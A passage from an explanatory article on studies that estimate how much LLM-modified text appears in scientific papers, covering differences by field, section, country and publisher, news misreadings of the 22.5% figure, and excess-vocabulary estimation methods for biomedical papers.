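| Electrical engineering and systems science | 18.0% (16.7–19.3) | 18.4% (17.8–19.0) |
| Statistics | 12.9% | chart only |
| bioRxiv | 10.3% | no estimate |
| Physics | 9.8% | chart only |
| Nature portfolio | 8.9% (8.2–9.6) | 9.4% (9.0–9.8) |
| Mathematics | 7.7% (7.1–8.3) | 4.1% (3.9–4.3) |

The study has no estimate for bioRxiv introductions because the team couldn't download the papers in bulk. The *Science* table lists 7.8% for mathematics instead of 7.7%, so its other numbers may also be off by a tenth of a point.

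Computer science and electrical engineering have much higher estimates than the other fields, by more than sampling error could explain. The order of the other fields is less certain. With about 2,000 abstracts a month, the intervals extend 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points either side of each estimate, so the half-point gap between bioRxiv and physics could easily be due to chance. The statistics sample was much smaller, which would make its interval about twice as wide. False positive rates also differ between fields by up to a percentage point, which makes small gaps even less reliable.

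Abstracts have more LLM text than introductions in computer science, by 2.9 percentage points, and in mathematics, by 3.6. In electrical engineering and the Nature portfolio, the estimates for introductions are slightly higher, but the intervals overlap. Mathematics stands out because its estimate for abstracts is nearly double the one for introductions. Liang and colleagues don't explain this difference. The reason may be that mathematicians often state their main theorems in the introduction, and an LLM can't reword a theorem much without changing its meaning.

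Zou told *Science*, in the report that *New Study* reproduces, that the team saw "the biggest increases in the areas that are actually closest to AI". The top of the table fits this, since arXiv's electrical engineering category includes speech, image and signal processing, where machine learning is common, and its statistics category has a subsection for machine learning.

Liang and colleagues suggest two reasons why computer scientists used LLMs more. They were more familiar with LLMs and had better access to them, and AI research moves so fast that authors may have used LLMs to publish sooner. The study can't separate these explanations, because AI is both the subject computer scientists know best and the one where they face the most pressure to publish quickly.

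### The rise after ChatGPT

The published curves stay low from January 2021 until the spring of 2023. The team estimated each month separately and did not smooth the curves, so random error would make them jump up and down. A climb that continues month after month is therefore stronger evidence than any single estimate.

The sharp increase began around May 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release. Zou took the early start to mean that "people were very quickly using it right from the start". The five-month lag is compatible with such quick adoption because papers take time to write. A paper that appeared in January 2023 was probably nearly finished when ChatGPT came out, and one begun that month might not have appeared until spring. The method would also have missed some early use, since it barely detects proofreading.

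The pace of growth since then has changed, although Liang and colleagues describe it as steady. The first version of the study, *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers*, has estimates for February 2024, which split the rise into two periods. The growth rates below assume that the increase started at the beginning of May 2023 in every field.

| Source (abstracts) | Estimate, February 2024 | Growth per month, May 2023 to February 2024 | Growth per month, February to September 2024 |
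|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 17.5% | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 14.4% | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Nature portfolio | 6.3% | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Mathematics | 4.9% | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |

The growth rate in computer science fell by about half from the first period to the second. Even if the increase had started the day after ChatGPT's release, the rate for the first period would be 1.0 percentage points a month, still higher than in the second period. In mathematics and the Nature portfolio, the rate stayed about the same and may have risen slightly, though differences of a tenth of a point are too small to be sure. The gap between computer science and mathematics still widened, from 12.6 points to 14.8.

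The slowdown could mean that most computer scientists who wanted an LLM's help with writing already had it by early 2024. It could also come from the method, which took its word rates for LLM text from GPT-3.5. The estimates would rise more slowly if authors switched to models with a different vocabulary or learned to remove the best-known marker words. The rise continued after September 2024. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), which used other methods, estimates that LLM-generated content in arXiv papers other than reviews grew from 6.2% in 2023 to 18.9% in 2025.

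This comparison works only for abstracts because the first version of the study gives conflicting numbers for introductions in February 2024, such as both 6.4% and 4.3% for the Nature portfolio.

### Four words that became common

The rise is also visible without a statistical model. Liang and colleagues ranked words by how much more often LLMs used them than human authors had before ChatGPT. The top four were "realm", "intricate", "showcasing" and "pivotal". In computer science abstracts on arXiv, all four were consistently rare from 2010 to 2022, then surged in 2023.

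The team chose the words by comparing LLM text with human text, not by looking for recently popular words, so the choice did not guarantee that the words would become more common in real papers, let alone in 2023. Gradual changes in research topics are also a poor explanation for a jump in four words that aren't tied to any particular topic.

Even after the surge, few readers would have noticed these words in a single paper. None of the four rose above about 160 occurrences per million words. At that rate, a given word would appear in roughly one in 30 abstracts of around 200 words.

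*Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers* reports that the same words became more frequent in introductions. The data for introductions leave out 2010 to 2020 because extracting the full text of so many papers would have taken too much computation. They can therefore confirm the recent rise but not the long flat period before it.

### Which parts of a paper had the most LLM text

In computer science papers, the team estimated that LLMs had modified a larger share of the text in abstracts, introductions, related-work sections (which discuss earlier research) and conclusions than in the sections on methods and experiments. Electrical engineering papers showed a similar pattern.

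Liang and colleagues attribute this to LLMs being good at summarising. Abstracts and conclusions summarise the rest of the paper, and a related-work section summarises other people's papers, so researchers may be more comfortable using LLMs there. A methods section has to record exactly what the researchers did, which an LLM can't know unless they tell it, and a small change in wording can make the description wrong.

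But part of the difference could come from the measurement. Methods and experiments sections are full of names, settings and numbers that an LLM would leave unchanged when rewriting. The same amount of rewriting might therefore change fewer words in a methods section than in an introduction, which would lower the estimated share of LLM text. The article's tests on mixtures of human and LLM text in known proportions used only abstracts and introductions, so we can't tell from them how large this effect is.

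The same pattern appears in another field and with another method. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* estimates that, by the end of 2025, authors had used LLMs in 68% of paragraphs in Discussion sections but only 32% in Methods sections. Both studies rely on word frequencies, though, so technical vocabulary could affect both results.

The study's estimates were high for related-work sections. In the *Science* report, Dmitry Kobak, a data scientist at the University of Tübingen, worries that authors will increasingly leave these sections to LLMs and that the sections will grow more alike. Developers might then train new LLMs on them, which could reinforce the similarity.

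### From sentences to papers

The 22.5% estimate doesn't tell us how many computer science abstracts contain LLM-modified text. That depends on how the modified sentences are spread out.

Imagine 1,000 abstracts with eight sentences each, or 8,000 sentences in all. If 22.5% of the sentences are LLM-modified, that makes 1,800. They could all sit in 225 abstracts that an LLM rewrote from start to finish, with the other 775 untouched. Or they could be spread over 450 abstracts with four modified sentences each. In general,

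share of papers affected = share of sentences modified ÷ average share modified within an affected paper

The formula is exact if affected and unaffected texts have the same average length. For example, if half the sentences in each affected abstract were modified, an estimate that 22.5% of all sentences were modified would mean that 22.5 ÷ 0.5 = 45% of abstracts were affected. The table shows the formula's results for the fields with the highest and lowest estimates.

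| Average share modified within an affected abstract | Computer science abstracts affected | Mathematics abstracts affected |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22.5% | 7.7% |
| 75% | 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 45% | 15% |
| 25% | 90% | 31% |
| 22.5% | 100% | 34% |

The share of computer science abstracts with at least one LLM-modified sentence could be anywhere from 22.5% to 100%. Some of the sentences counted as LLM-modified are false positives, so the true minimum is nearer 20%. The study can't narrow this range because it doesn't identify which sentences an LLM modified, so it can't show how many are in the same abstract.

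The minimum is unlikely, since it requires every author who used an LLM to have let it write or heavily rewrite the whole abstract. In the peer-review study, the team classified sentences, rather than whole reviews, as human or LLM-written. Liang explains in the thesis that this was partly because reviewers were unlikely to generate an entire review with ChatGPT and more likely to use it for individual sentences or passages. The team also tried classifying whole reviews, but the estimates were slightly less accurate and tended to be too high.

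The test with restructured abstracts is another reason to expect the share of affected abstracts to be well above 22.5%. The method counted only about half of the text in those abstracts as LLM-modified, even though the LLM had changed them throughout. If all LLM use were of this kind, the 50% row of the table would apply, and about 45% of computer science abstracts would be affected.

The total number of papers written with some help from an LLM would be even higher, because papers whose authors used one only to correct grammar add almost nothing to the estimate. An estimate based on abstracts also entirely misses papers with an LLM-written introduction and an untouched abstract.

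Estimates of LLM use can differ greatly depending on whether they count paragraphs, sections or whole papers. The biomedical study estimated LLM use in 32% of Methods paragraphs, but more than half of the papers had signs of it somewhere in that section, and 89% had them somewhere in the full text.

Counting abstracts instead of sentences can also change how fields compare. If computer scientists who use an LLM let it write their whole abstract, while biologists use it for one sentence in four, LLMs would affect 22.5% of computer science abstracts and 41% of bioRxiv abstracts, even though the estimate for sentences is more than twice as high in computer science. There is no evidence that habits differ this much, but the table of estimates by field ranks fields by the amount of LLM-written text, which may not match a ranking by how many researchers use LLMs.

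### How news reports put the result

In *Science*, Jacobs (2025) reported that up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of LLM input, under the headline *One-fifth of computer science papers may include AI content*. The table in the Chinese version of the article labels all seven estimates as shares of papers.

Others repeated the mistake. *The Silent Revolution*, an article from the United Nations University (UNU), reported the result as one-fifth of computer science papers. An accompanying UNU page charts the estimates as percentages of abstracts and shows computer science rising from approximately 0%, although the estimate for November 2022 was 2.4%. The beSpacific blog post *Computer science papers rife with AI* quotes the news outlet Semafor as reporting that up to 22% of all computer science papers "might contain some AI-generated content".

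The word "some" makes the error worse. One-fifth is about right as a minimum, but "up to 22%" presents it as a maximum. If an LLM had modified half of each affected abstract, the true share would be twice as high, even without counting papers where an LLM had modified only other sections.

The study's abstract is easy to misread because it reports that growth was largest for computer science papers, "up to 22%", without stating that this is a percentage of sentences. The Tribune's *Computer science research papers show fastest uptake of AI use in writing* quotes that line without adding the unit. Briefly's summary of the *Fast Company* article correctly gives the figure as 22.5% of sentences.

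## Which authors and papers used LLMs more, and why?

Within computer science, the estimated share of LLM text was slightly higher for authors who often posted preprints, papers that closely resembled another paper, and shorter papers. None of these gaps exceeded 4.3 percentage points. Later studies find much larger differences between countries. By one estimate for 2025, authors used LLMs to help with 85% of biomedical papers from South Korea and 28% of those from the UK.

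### Three comparisons within computer science

Liang and colleagues split arXiv computer science papers into two groups in three ways, and estimated the LLM-modified share for each group in each quarter. The table shows their results for abstracts in the quarter that ended in September 2024, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Basis of comparison | Group with more LLM text | Group with less LLM text | Gap |
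|---|---|---|---|
| First author's preprints in a year | Three or more: 22.9% (21.7–24.1) | Two or fewer: 20.0% (19.2–20.8) | 2.9 points |
| Distance to the most similar abstract | Below the median: 23.0% (22.3–23.7) | Above the median: 18.7% (18.0–19.4) | 4.3 points |
| Length of the full text | Up to 5,000 words: 22.0% (21.2–22.8) | Over 5,000 words: 19.3% (18.6–20.0) | 2.7 points |

The two intervals in each row don't overlap, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. But they are small compared with the 14.8-point gap between computer science and mathematics. Even among authors who posted only one or two preprints a year, LLMs had modified about a fifth of the sentences in abstracts, so the rise in computer science didn't come mainly from a prolific minority. In introductions, the estimates were 20.9% for authors who posted more often and 17.8% for the rest, and shorter papers again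 had more LLM text than longer ones.

A gap like this could arise if researchers in one branch of computer science both post more papers and use ChatGPT more. The team therefore repeated the comparisons within three arXiv subcategories: computer vision, machine learning, and computation and language. The gaps for posting frequency and similarity held in all three. The gap for length held in computer vision and machine learning but was not consistent in computation and language. Liang and colleagues suggest that the sample there was too small, because they had determined the full length of only some papers.

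These subcategories are still very broad. Machine learning, for example, includes both mathematical theory and practical applications, and LLM use may well differ between them. The team also compared one characteristic at a time. Someone who posts many short papers on a popular topic belongs to the higher group in every row of the table, so the three gaps may partly come from the same papers.

### Frequent posters and short papers

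Liang and colleagues suggest that competition explains the higher share of LLM-written text among authors who post preprints often. An author who wants to post several papers a year has a reason to speed up the writing. Liang and colleagues didn't check whether conferences or journals accepted the preprints.

Using ChatGPT may also have helped some authors reach three preprints, since Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that LLM use accelerates authors' output. The Stanford team lacked complete author data for 2024, so it sorted that year's papers by how many preprints their first authors had posted in 2023, a count that LLM use in 2024 can't have raised. But an author who started using ChatGPT early in 2023 could have posted more that year and kept using it in 2024. Sorting authors by their output in 2022, before ChatGPT, would avoid this problem.

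In biomedical papers, LLM text increased more among scientists with fewer publications, which seems at first to contradict the Stanford result. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found this in *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Non-English-Speaking and Less Established Scientists*, an analysis of more than two million papers from 2021 to 2024. The difference was clear for corresponding authors, who generally oversee a project. For first authors, who usually write the draft, it was clear in English-speaking countries but only 0.4 percentage points elsewhere.

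The two studies define productivity differently, which probably explains the apparent conflict. Liu and colleagues compared the top 5% of scientists, by total number of publications, with everyone else, which mostly separates established scientists from the rest. The Stanford team counted first-authored preprints in a single year, which picks out people who were writing a lot at the time. A professor with 300 publications could rank high on the first measure and low on the second if they weren't the first author of anything in 2023.

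One explanation for the high share in computer science is that familiarity with AI leads to more LLM use. Liu and colleagues also found some evidence for this. Biomedical authors who had already published AI research showed an extra increase in LLM use of 1.2 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. This effect is far smaller than the gaps between computer science and most other fields, but it may be a poor guide to computer science, where nearly everyone has some contact with AI.

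To explain why LLM use was higher in shorter papers, Liang and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to produce more papers may rely more on LLMs, while those with more comprehensive work rely less. Computer science conferences usually limit the number of pages, so much of the extra text in a longer paper is probably in its appendix. A long appendix can be a sign of thorough work, but it can also contain mathematical proofs. If papers with many proofs, like mathematics papers, contain little LLM-written text, the difference between short and long papers could come from the type of research rather than from haste.

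### Do crowded topics attract LLMs, or do LLMs make papers alike?

The largest of the three gaps is between papers whose abstracts closely resemble another paper's and papers whose abstracts don't. To measure similarity, the team used an OpenAI model to convert every abstract into a vector, a list of numbers. Abstracts with similar content or wording get similar vectors. The team then measured the distance from each abstract to its nearest neighbour among the other computer science abstracts, and split the papers at the median distance.

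In a crowded area, several research groups may be racing to publish on the same problem, which could push them to write with LLMs. Alternatively, LLMs could be making the abstracts similar by giving different authors' work the same style, or even the same content. Liang and colleagues add that authors might seek this similarity if they think LLM prose sounds more prestigious than their own.

To test these explanations, the team measured how close papers from 2023 were to papers from 2022, almost all of which people had written without ChatGPT. That closeness should show how crowded a topic already was. If crowding led authors to use LLMs, papers with high LLM use should have been closer to the 2022 papers than those with low use, but the two groups were about equally close. The groups differed more when the team compared the 2023 papers with one another, and those with more LLM text were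 closer together. This favours the idea that LLMs make papers alike, since the papers with high use didn't seem to come from areas that had been more crowded in 2022.

Liang and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. One reason for caution is that many computer scientists began to study chatbots after ChatGPT's release, and their papers would have resembled one another more than they resembled papers from 2022. If these researchers also used ChatGPT heavily, the same pattern would appear even if LLMs had no effect on similarity.

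The vectors reflect wording as well as content, so LLM phrasing could move a paper's vector away from the human prose of 2022 and hide that its topic was already crowded. Similar distances to the 2022 papers therefore don't prove that the two groups started from equally crowded areas.

Even if LLMs did cause the similarity, it might be in the wording rather than the research. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that LLM-modified scientific texts use a narrower range of words and favour certain sentence constructions. Polishing two abstracts with the same LLM could therefore make them more alike even if their findings differed. A more direct test would be to have an LLM rewrite abstracts from 2022 and measure how much more similar they became. The research would be the same, so any change would come from the rewriting.

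### Region and language

The Stanford team also compared papers by the location of their authors' institutions. In biology preprints on bioRxiv, estimated LLM use was slightly higher for China and continental Europe than for North America and the UK. In arXiv computer science papers, the estimates for the four regions were similar. The article plots these estimates as curves but doesn't give the numbers.

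Countries with similar final estimates may have had different growth in LLM use. Wu and Yao found that, in papers from 2021, the method's false positive rate was higher in countries where English is the dominant language. So if papers from Britain and China have the same estimate in 2024, the real increase was probably larger in China. After subtracting false positives, Liang and colleagues did find that China had the largest relative increase in computer science.

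Liu and colleagues estimated that the share of AI-generated sentences in biomedical papers from English-speaking countries rose from 6% before ChatGPT to 17% by the end of 2024. In papers from other countries, it rose from 4% to 20%. The final estimates differ by 3 percentage points, but the increases, 11 and 16 points, differ by 5.

Liu and colleagues also report these increases as growth of 183% and about 400%, which makes the difference look larger than it is. The starting values of 6% and 4% are false positives, and dividing by a smaller starting value gives a higher growth rate. In their regression, which adjusts for other characteristics of the papers, the increase was 2 percentage points larger in non-English-speaking countries, on average over the period after ChatGPT's release.

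The differences between countries also fit a language-based explanation. Between 2021–2022 and 2023–2024, the average estimate rose from 5% to 8% in the Netherlands, which ranks first in an index of English proficiency, and from 4% to 14% in China, which ranks 91st. Across all the countries, higher proficiency went with a smaller increase (correlation −0.65). Liu and colleagues then followed individual scientists who had published both before and after ChatGPT's release, and again found larger increases in non-English-speaking countries. A change in who was publishing therefore can't fully explain the difference.

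However, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, an institution's address is only a rough guide to its researchers' first language. A Chinese scientist working in California, for example, counts as North American. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) studied roughly 226,000 science and engineering graduates of US universities, and knew where some of them had gone to high school or taken their first degree. AI writing was more common in the dissertations of students from non-English-speaking countries.

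False positives on non-native English are unlikely to explain the difference, though the detectors of early 2023 did mistake such writing for AI text. Gross and colleagues used Pangram, a commercial detector, and found no AI writing in dissertations from before 2023, when foreign students were also writing in a second language.

Scientists who struggle with English have more to gain from an LLM, and the help they need may also raise the estimates. If an author writes a paper in Chinese and asks ChatGPT to translate it, nearly every English word comes from the LLM. The Stanford method would probably count much of that text as LLM-modified, even though the author wrote the original paper. A grammar check on a native speaker's paper would add almost nothing to the estimate.

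### Country figures for 2025

The differences look much larger in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, where Lena Holzwarth and colleagues estimated the share of papers, not sentences, with signs of LLM use anywhere in the main text. The table gives their 2025 results for some of the 20 countries with the most papers. The last column shows how many papers in 2022 already contained at least one of their 251 marker words.

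| Country of first author's institution | LLM-assisted papers, 2025 | Standard error | Papers with a marker word, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 85% | 2 points | 72% |
| China | 82% | 2 points | 75% |
| Taiwan | 80% | 4 points | 77% |
| Spain | 70% | 7 points | 86% |
| India | 69% | 5 points | 86% |
| Japan | 55% | 4 points | 68% |
| Germany | 53% | 4 points | 90% |
| United States | 39% | 5 points | 93% |
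| France | 33% | 11 points | 88% |
| United Kingdom | 28% | 7 points | 91% |
| Mainly native-English countries | 37% | 3 points | 92% |
| All other countries | 72% | 2 points | 79% |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of an estimate. The UK's interval is roughly 14% to 42%, so its exact rank is unreliable. The gap between the last two rows is far too large to be sampling error.

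The gap between mainly native-English countries and all others could still be partly an effect of the method, which assumes that nearly every LLM-assisted paper contains at least one marker word. When some don't, the estimate is too low. The proportional error is largest where most papers already contained such words before LLMs, because the estimate then depends on a small change in the number of papers without them. If 2% of LLM-assisted papers contained none of the words, a rough calculation from the published frequencies would raise the estimate for mainly native-English countries from 37% to about 55%, and the one for all other countries from 72% to about 80%. The ranking of the two groups is much more certain than the size of the gap. Holzwarth and colleagues also warn that some of the country figures are lower bounds.

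*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a similar ranking. It calculated lower bounds on LLM use in the abstracts of papers published in 2024. These were about 5% for the UK and Australia, and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. The lower bounds for men and women were almost the same, at 11% and 10%.

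Difficulty with English doesn't explain every country's position. In 2022, Japanese papers contained marker words even less often than Chinese or South Korean ones, which suggests that many authors in Japan also found English difficult. Yet the estimate for Japan is 27 points below China's. Access to professional editors, universities' attitudes to AI and the mix of research fields could also matter, but the country figures can't separate their effects.

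### Institutions and publishers

Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, analysed 7.3 million articles from four publishers (Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS) and found more LLM-associated language in those from lower-ranked institutions than in those from elite universities. Among regions, the main predictors were economic development and how close the region is to having English as its primary language.

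Liu and colleagues found the same pattern for institutions in biomedicine, both in English-speaking countries and elsewhere. Papers from lower-ranked institutions in English-speaking countries had about the same increase as papers from top-ranked institutions in other countries. Liu and colleagues suggest that leading universities offer more writing support and training, which an LLM can partly replace. AI writing was also more common in US dissertations from lower-ranked programmes.

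Siler also found higher rates at young for-profit publishers than at their competitors. Of the four publishers, Frontiers and MDPI fit that description. Kobak and colleagues' study of 2024 abstracts also estimated relatively high rates for both, with at least 20% in Frontiers journals, 21% in MDPI journals, and 25% in *Sensors*, an MDPI journal.

These differences may come from the authors more than from the journals. If a publisher attracts many papers from countries with high LLM use, its average LLM use will be high even if its editors treat LLM text as other editors do. The same problem affects comparisons by journal rank. Tech & Learning's *Academics Use AI To Write Papers Too, Says New Research* describes a study of finance papers in which LLM use was higher in lower-ranked journals and among authors from non-English-speaking countries. Authors from those countries may also publish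 more often in lower-ranked journals.

### How reviewers read LLM-like prose

Scientists who write in a second language have good reason to want more polished English. *Style over Substance?* (2026) cites preliminary evidence from an experiment, limited to abstracts, in which readers rated identical scientific content lower when the English sounded less native.

Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, looked for the same bias in real peer reviews, and for signs that ChatGPT had reduced it. Haley Lepp also co-wrote the Stanford study of papers. They analysed 76,453 reviews of papers submitted between 2018 and 2024 to ICLR, a machine learning conference whose reviewers don't see authors' names. They used language models to find sentences in which reviewers praised or criticised the clarity of the writing, then compared papers by where their authors worked.

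Papers with more authors in countries where English is less widely spoken received lower scores, and reviewers praised their clarity less and criticized it more. This held after adjusting for reviewers' comments on other qualities, such as accuracy and novelty. After ChatGPT's release, the differences shrank a little, but for most groups the change was not statistically significant. The exception was authors in China, whom reviewers no longer seemed to rate more harshly than others.

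Lepp and Smith couldn't tell whether ChatGPT caused even this improvement, because they didn't know which authors had used it. The number of submissions and the mix of countries were also changing quickly. Their analysis doesn't prove that the lower scores were unfair either, since some papers may really have been harder to follow.

To find out why so little had changed, Lepp interviewed 14 people involved with ICLR, 13 of whom had a first language other than English. Reviewers said that before ChatGPT, they had guessed at an anonymous author's background from missing plurals, wrong tenses and long, awkward sentences. Now some took "delve" and flowery phrasing as signs of ChatGPT, and ChatGPT as a sign that the author wasn't a native speaker. One reviewer admitted that both grammatical errors and AI-sounding prose made a paper harder to trust, and recognized that this left authors in a bind.

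Several interviewees also got less help from colleagues than before. One recalled that supervisors and senior students used to correct the language in drafts, but now commented only on the larger points and left the grammar and rephrasing to the author. For this person, ChatGPT had replaced some of that help.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because Lepp and Smith recruited volunteers, partly through social media, and people with strong feelings about language may have been more likely to respond. They do show that some reviewers make these inferences, and that some authors expect this and try to remove the telltale words before submitting. If scientists writing in a second language try to remove these words more than native speakers do, methods based on word frequencies will underestimate LLM use most in the groups where it is already highest.

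## What do other studies find, up to 2026?

Estimates of the share of biomedical papers published in 2025 that contain LLM-written or LLM-edited text range from 12% to 77%, and one estimate for December 2025 reaches 89%. The estimates differ mainly because the studies measure different things. The share of sentences is much smaller than the share of papers, and methods that detect light editing give much higher estimates than those that detect only machine-written passages. Several of the published figures are also minimums.

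### Counting excess words

The Stanford method needs a sample of LLM text, which requires choosing a model and a prompt. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues avoided that choice by borrowing an idea from studies of excess deaths. Researchers had estimated the toll of the COVID-19 pandemic by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak and colleagues did the same with word frequencies, using 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research.

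For each word, they compared the share of 2024 abstracts containing it with the share expected if nobody wrote with an LLM. They estimated the expected share by continuing the word's growth between 2021 and 2022 for two more years. If the word had become rarer, they used its 2022 share, which keeps the estimate of the excess cautious.

A word's frequency gap is its observed share minus its expected share. For "potential", the gap was 5.2 percentage points. Rare words can't have large gaps, but some were many times as common as expected, including "delves", which was 28 times as common.

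Word frequencies change every year, so the team also looked at earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap above one percentage point. The pandemic then made words such as "covid" and "lockdown" more common, and 190 words passed the team's thresholds for excess use in 2021, compared with 454 in 2024. The pandemic words were nearly all about subject matter, whereas 379 of the 2024 words were style words, such as "crucial" and "notably", which fit a paper on any topic. Those 379 are the study's marker words, and about two thirds of them are verbs.

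If LLMs are the only reason "potential" became more common than expected, at least 5.2% of the abstracts were LLM-assisted. Many LLM-assisted abstracts don't contain "potential", so the team raised this minimum by counting abstracts with at least one word from a set. For a set of 291 rarer marker words, the share of such abstracts was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. For a set of ten common ones, including "across", "insights" and "within", it was 13.4 points higher. The study's main result, the average of the two, is that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts were LLM-assisted. About 1.5 million papers enter PubMed each year, so this amounts to at least 200,000 papers a year.

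Kobak and colleagues adjusted the set of ten words by hand to make the gap as large as possible, which could have inflated it. But they selected the 291 rarer words automatically, with a simple frequency cut-off, and got nearly the same result. The agreement is weaker evidence that the background rates are right, because the team extrapolated them in the same way for both sets.

Other studies that used frequency gaps found similar values for 2024, between 12% and 16%. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) concludes from several such studies that around 10% of papers published in 2024, or slightly more, show signs of LLM involvement. Kobak and colleagues suspected that the true share was much higher. They found gaps above 30% in some groups of papers and argued that these might be the groups whose authors did least to hide their LLM use.

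### Why the gap is too small

The frequency gap can be far below the true share, and a short derivation shows why. Let β be the share of texts that are LLM-assisted, q the observed share of texts containing a word, and p the word's background rate. (In the Stanford model, q was a word's rate in LLM text. Here it is the rate in all the texts, human and LLM together.) Let r be the share of LLM-assisted texts that contain the word. Then

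q = (1 − β)p + βr

and solving for β gives

β = (q − p) / (r − p)

Nobody can observe r, because nobody knows which texts are LLM-assisted. But r can't be more than 1, so

β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

The denominator is less than 1, which makes this minimum higher than the plain gap, q − p.

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, the August 2026 study by Lena Holzwarth, Kobak and a colleague, gives the word "these" as an example. In December 2025, it appeared in 50% of the abstracts they studied, against a background rate of 33%. The frequency gap is 17 percentage points. But a third of the LLM-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, so they added nothing to the gap. Only the other 67% could, and the minimum becomes

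(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.17 / 0.67 = 0.25

So at least 25% of the abstracts were LLM-assisted. This figure is very cautious, because it would be exact only if every LLM-assisted abstract contained "these". If 60% of them did, the share would be 0.17 / (0.60 − 0.33), or 63%.

### From a minimum to an estimate

Holzwarth and colleagues dealt with the unknown r by looking for a set of words so large that nearly every LLM-assisted text contains at least one of them. With such a set, r is close to 1, so the minimum is close to the true share.

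The formula is easier to follow in terms of papers with no marker words. Written another way, it is

1 − (1 − q) / (1 − p)

which is the proportion by which such papers have become rarer than expected. The team's comparison of countries used a set of 251 marker words. In 2022, 17% of all the papers contained none of them, and by 2025 only 5% did. Allowing for the earlier trend, that is a drop of 68%, so the estimate is that 68% of the 2025 papers were LLM-assisted. The frequency gap for the same words is only about 11 percentage points, because most papers already contained one of them before ChatGPT.

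The choice of words is a compromise. If the set is too small, many LLM-assisted texts contain none of its words. The 200 rarest markers gave a minimum of only 11% for abstracts in December 2025, less than the word "these" gave on its own. With too large a set, nearly every human-written paper contains at least one of the words, so the estimate depends on the few papers that contain none. For example, if the background rate is 99% and the observed share is 99.5%, the formula gives 50%, but if the background rate is really 99.2%, it gives 38%.

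Holzwarth and colleagues ranked their 379 words by frequency and tried 19 cut-offs, each time including every word rarer than the cut-off. They discarded any result with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points and kept the highest of the rest. They estimated the background rates by fitting a straight line to five years of data, 2018 to 2022, instead of the two years used in the earlier study.

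Picking the highest of several uncertain results tends to give an overestimate, so the team tested the whole procedure on artificial data with a known answer. They generated 100,000 texts for each of two periods, before and after LLMs, with 500 marker words. On average, a marker word appeared in 4% of the human texts and was between 1.5 and 6 times as common in the LLM texts. The estimate was within two percentage points of the true share of LLM texts at every level tested, from 0% to 100%, while the largest frequency gap was far too low as an estimate of that share.

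The simulation was easier than the real task. All of its LLM texts used marker words at the same raised rates, and the computer drew each word independently. Under those conditions, if 20% of human texts contain none of the words in a set, only about one LLM text in 400 contains none of them. But a real author may accept just two of ChatGPT's suggestions, neither of which contains a marker word. The simulation also supplied the correct background rates, which the team had to extrapolate for real papers. It therefore confirms that the arithmetic works if nearly all LLM-assisted texts contain a marker word, but can't show whether real ones do.

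### Nine in ten biomedical papers

The team applied the method to 1,194,287 papers published from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, an open archive of biomedical articles. They estimated that 19% of full papers were LLM-assisted in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. For December 2025, the estimate was 89%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 95%.

A long section gives authors more chances to use an LLM, and the LLM more chances to use a marker word. To compare sections more fairly, the team also took a random 255-word extract from each, about the length of an abstract.

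| Part of the paper | Whole section, 2024 | Whole section, December 2025 | 255-word extract, 2024 | 255-word extract, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 31% | 68% | 32% | 67% |
| Introduction | 34% | 63% | 30% | 59% |
| Methods | 29% | 54% | 14% | 32% |
| Results | 30% | 58% | 20% | 46% |
| Discussion | 43% | 78% | 35% | 68% |
| Full paper | 52% | 89% | 21% | 40% |

The Methods section has the largest difference between whole sections and extracts, which suggests that authors used LLMs for only parts of it.

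The bottom row is slightly inconsistent. A random extract from a full paper comes from one of the four main sections, so the estimate for such extracts should be close to the sections' average. Weighted by typical section length, that average is about 49% for December 2025, but the full-paper estimate is 40%. The full-paper estimates are probably too low, as one would expect if some short LLM-assisted passages contain no marker word.

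The 89% is the share of papers with any detectable LLM editing, however little. Andrew Gray of University College London made this point in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. He said that current methods can't distinguish papers an LLM wrote from papers whose language it only polished.

Holzwarth and colleagues also kept only English-language articles with the four standard sections, which left 1.6 million of the 7.1 million they downloaded, before they restricted the years. Three large multidisciplinary journals, *Scientific Reports*, *Nature Communications* and *PLoS ONE*, supplied about a sixth of the final set. The result may not hold for biomedical journals that charge readers, let alone for history or law.

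### How 13.5% became 31%

Kobak co-wrote both biomedical studies, whose estimates for 2024 abstracts are 13.5% and 31%. Kobak first suspected a calculation error in the new results, according to 王, but repeated checks found none. Kobak attributes the higher estimate to a more sensitive method that estimates actual use instead of a minimum.

That probably explains most of the increase from 13.5% to 31%, since both studies drew on the same list of marker words. But the first study covered all of PubMed, while the second covered only articles from an open-access archive. The first study found much larger frequency gaps for Frontiers and MDPI, two big open-access publishers, than for PubMed as a whole. If such publishers make up a larger share of the archive than of PubMed, some of the increase comes from the difference in papers. Neither study applied both methods to the same 2024 abstracts,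 so the size of that part is unknown.

### A third way of using marker words

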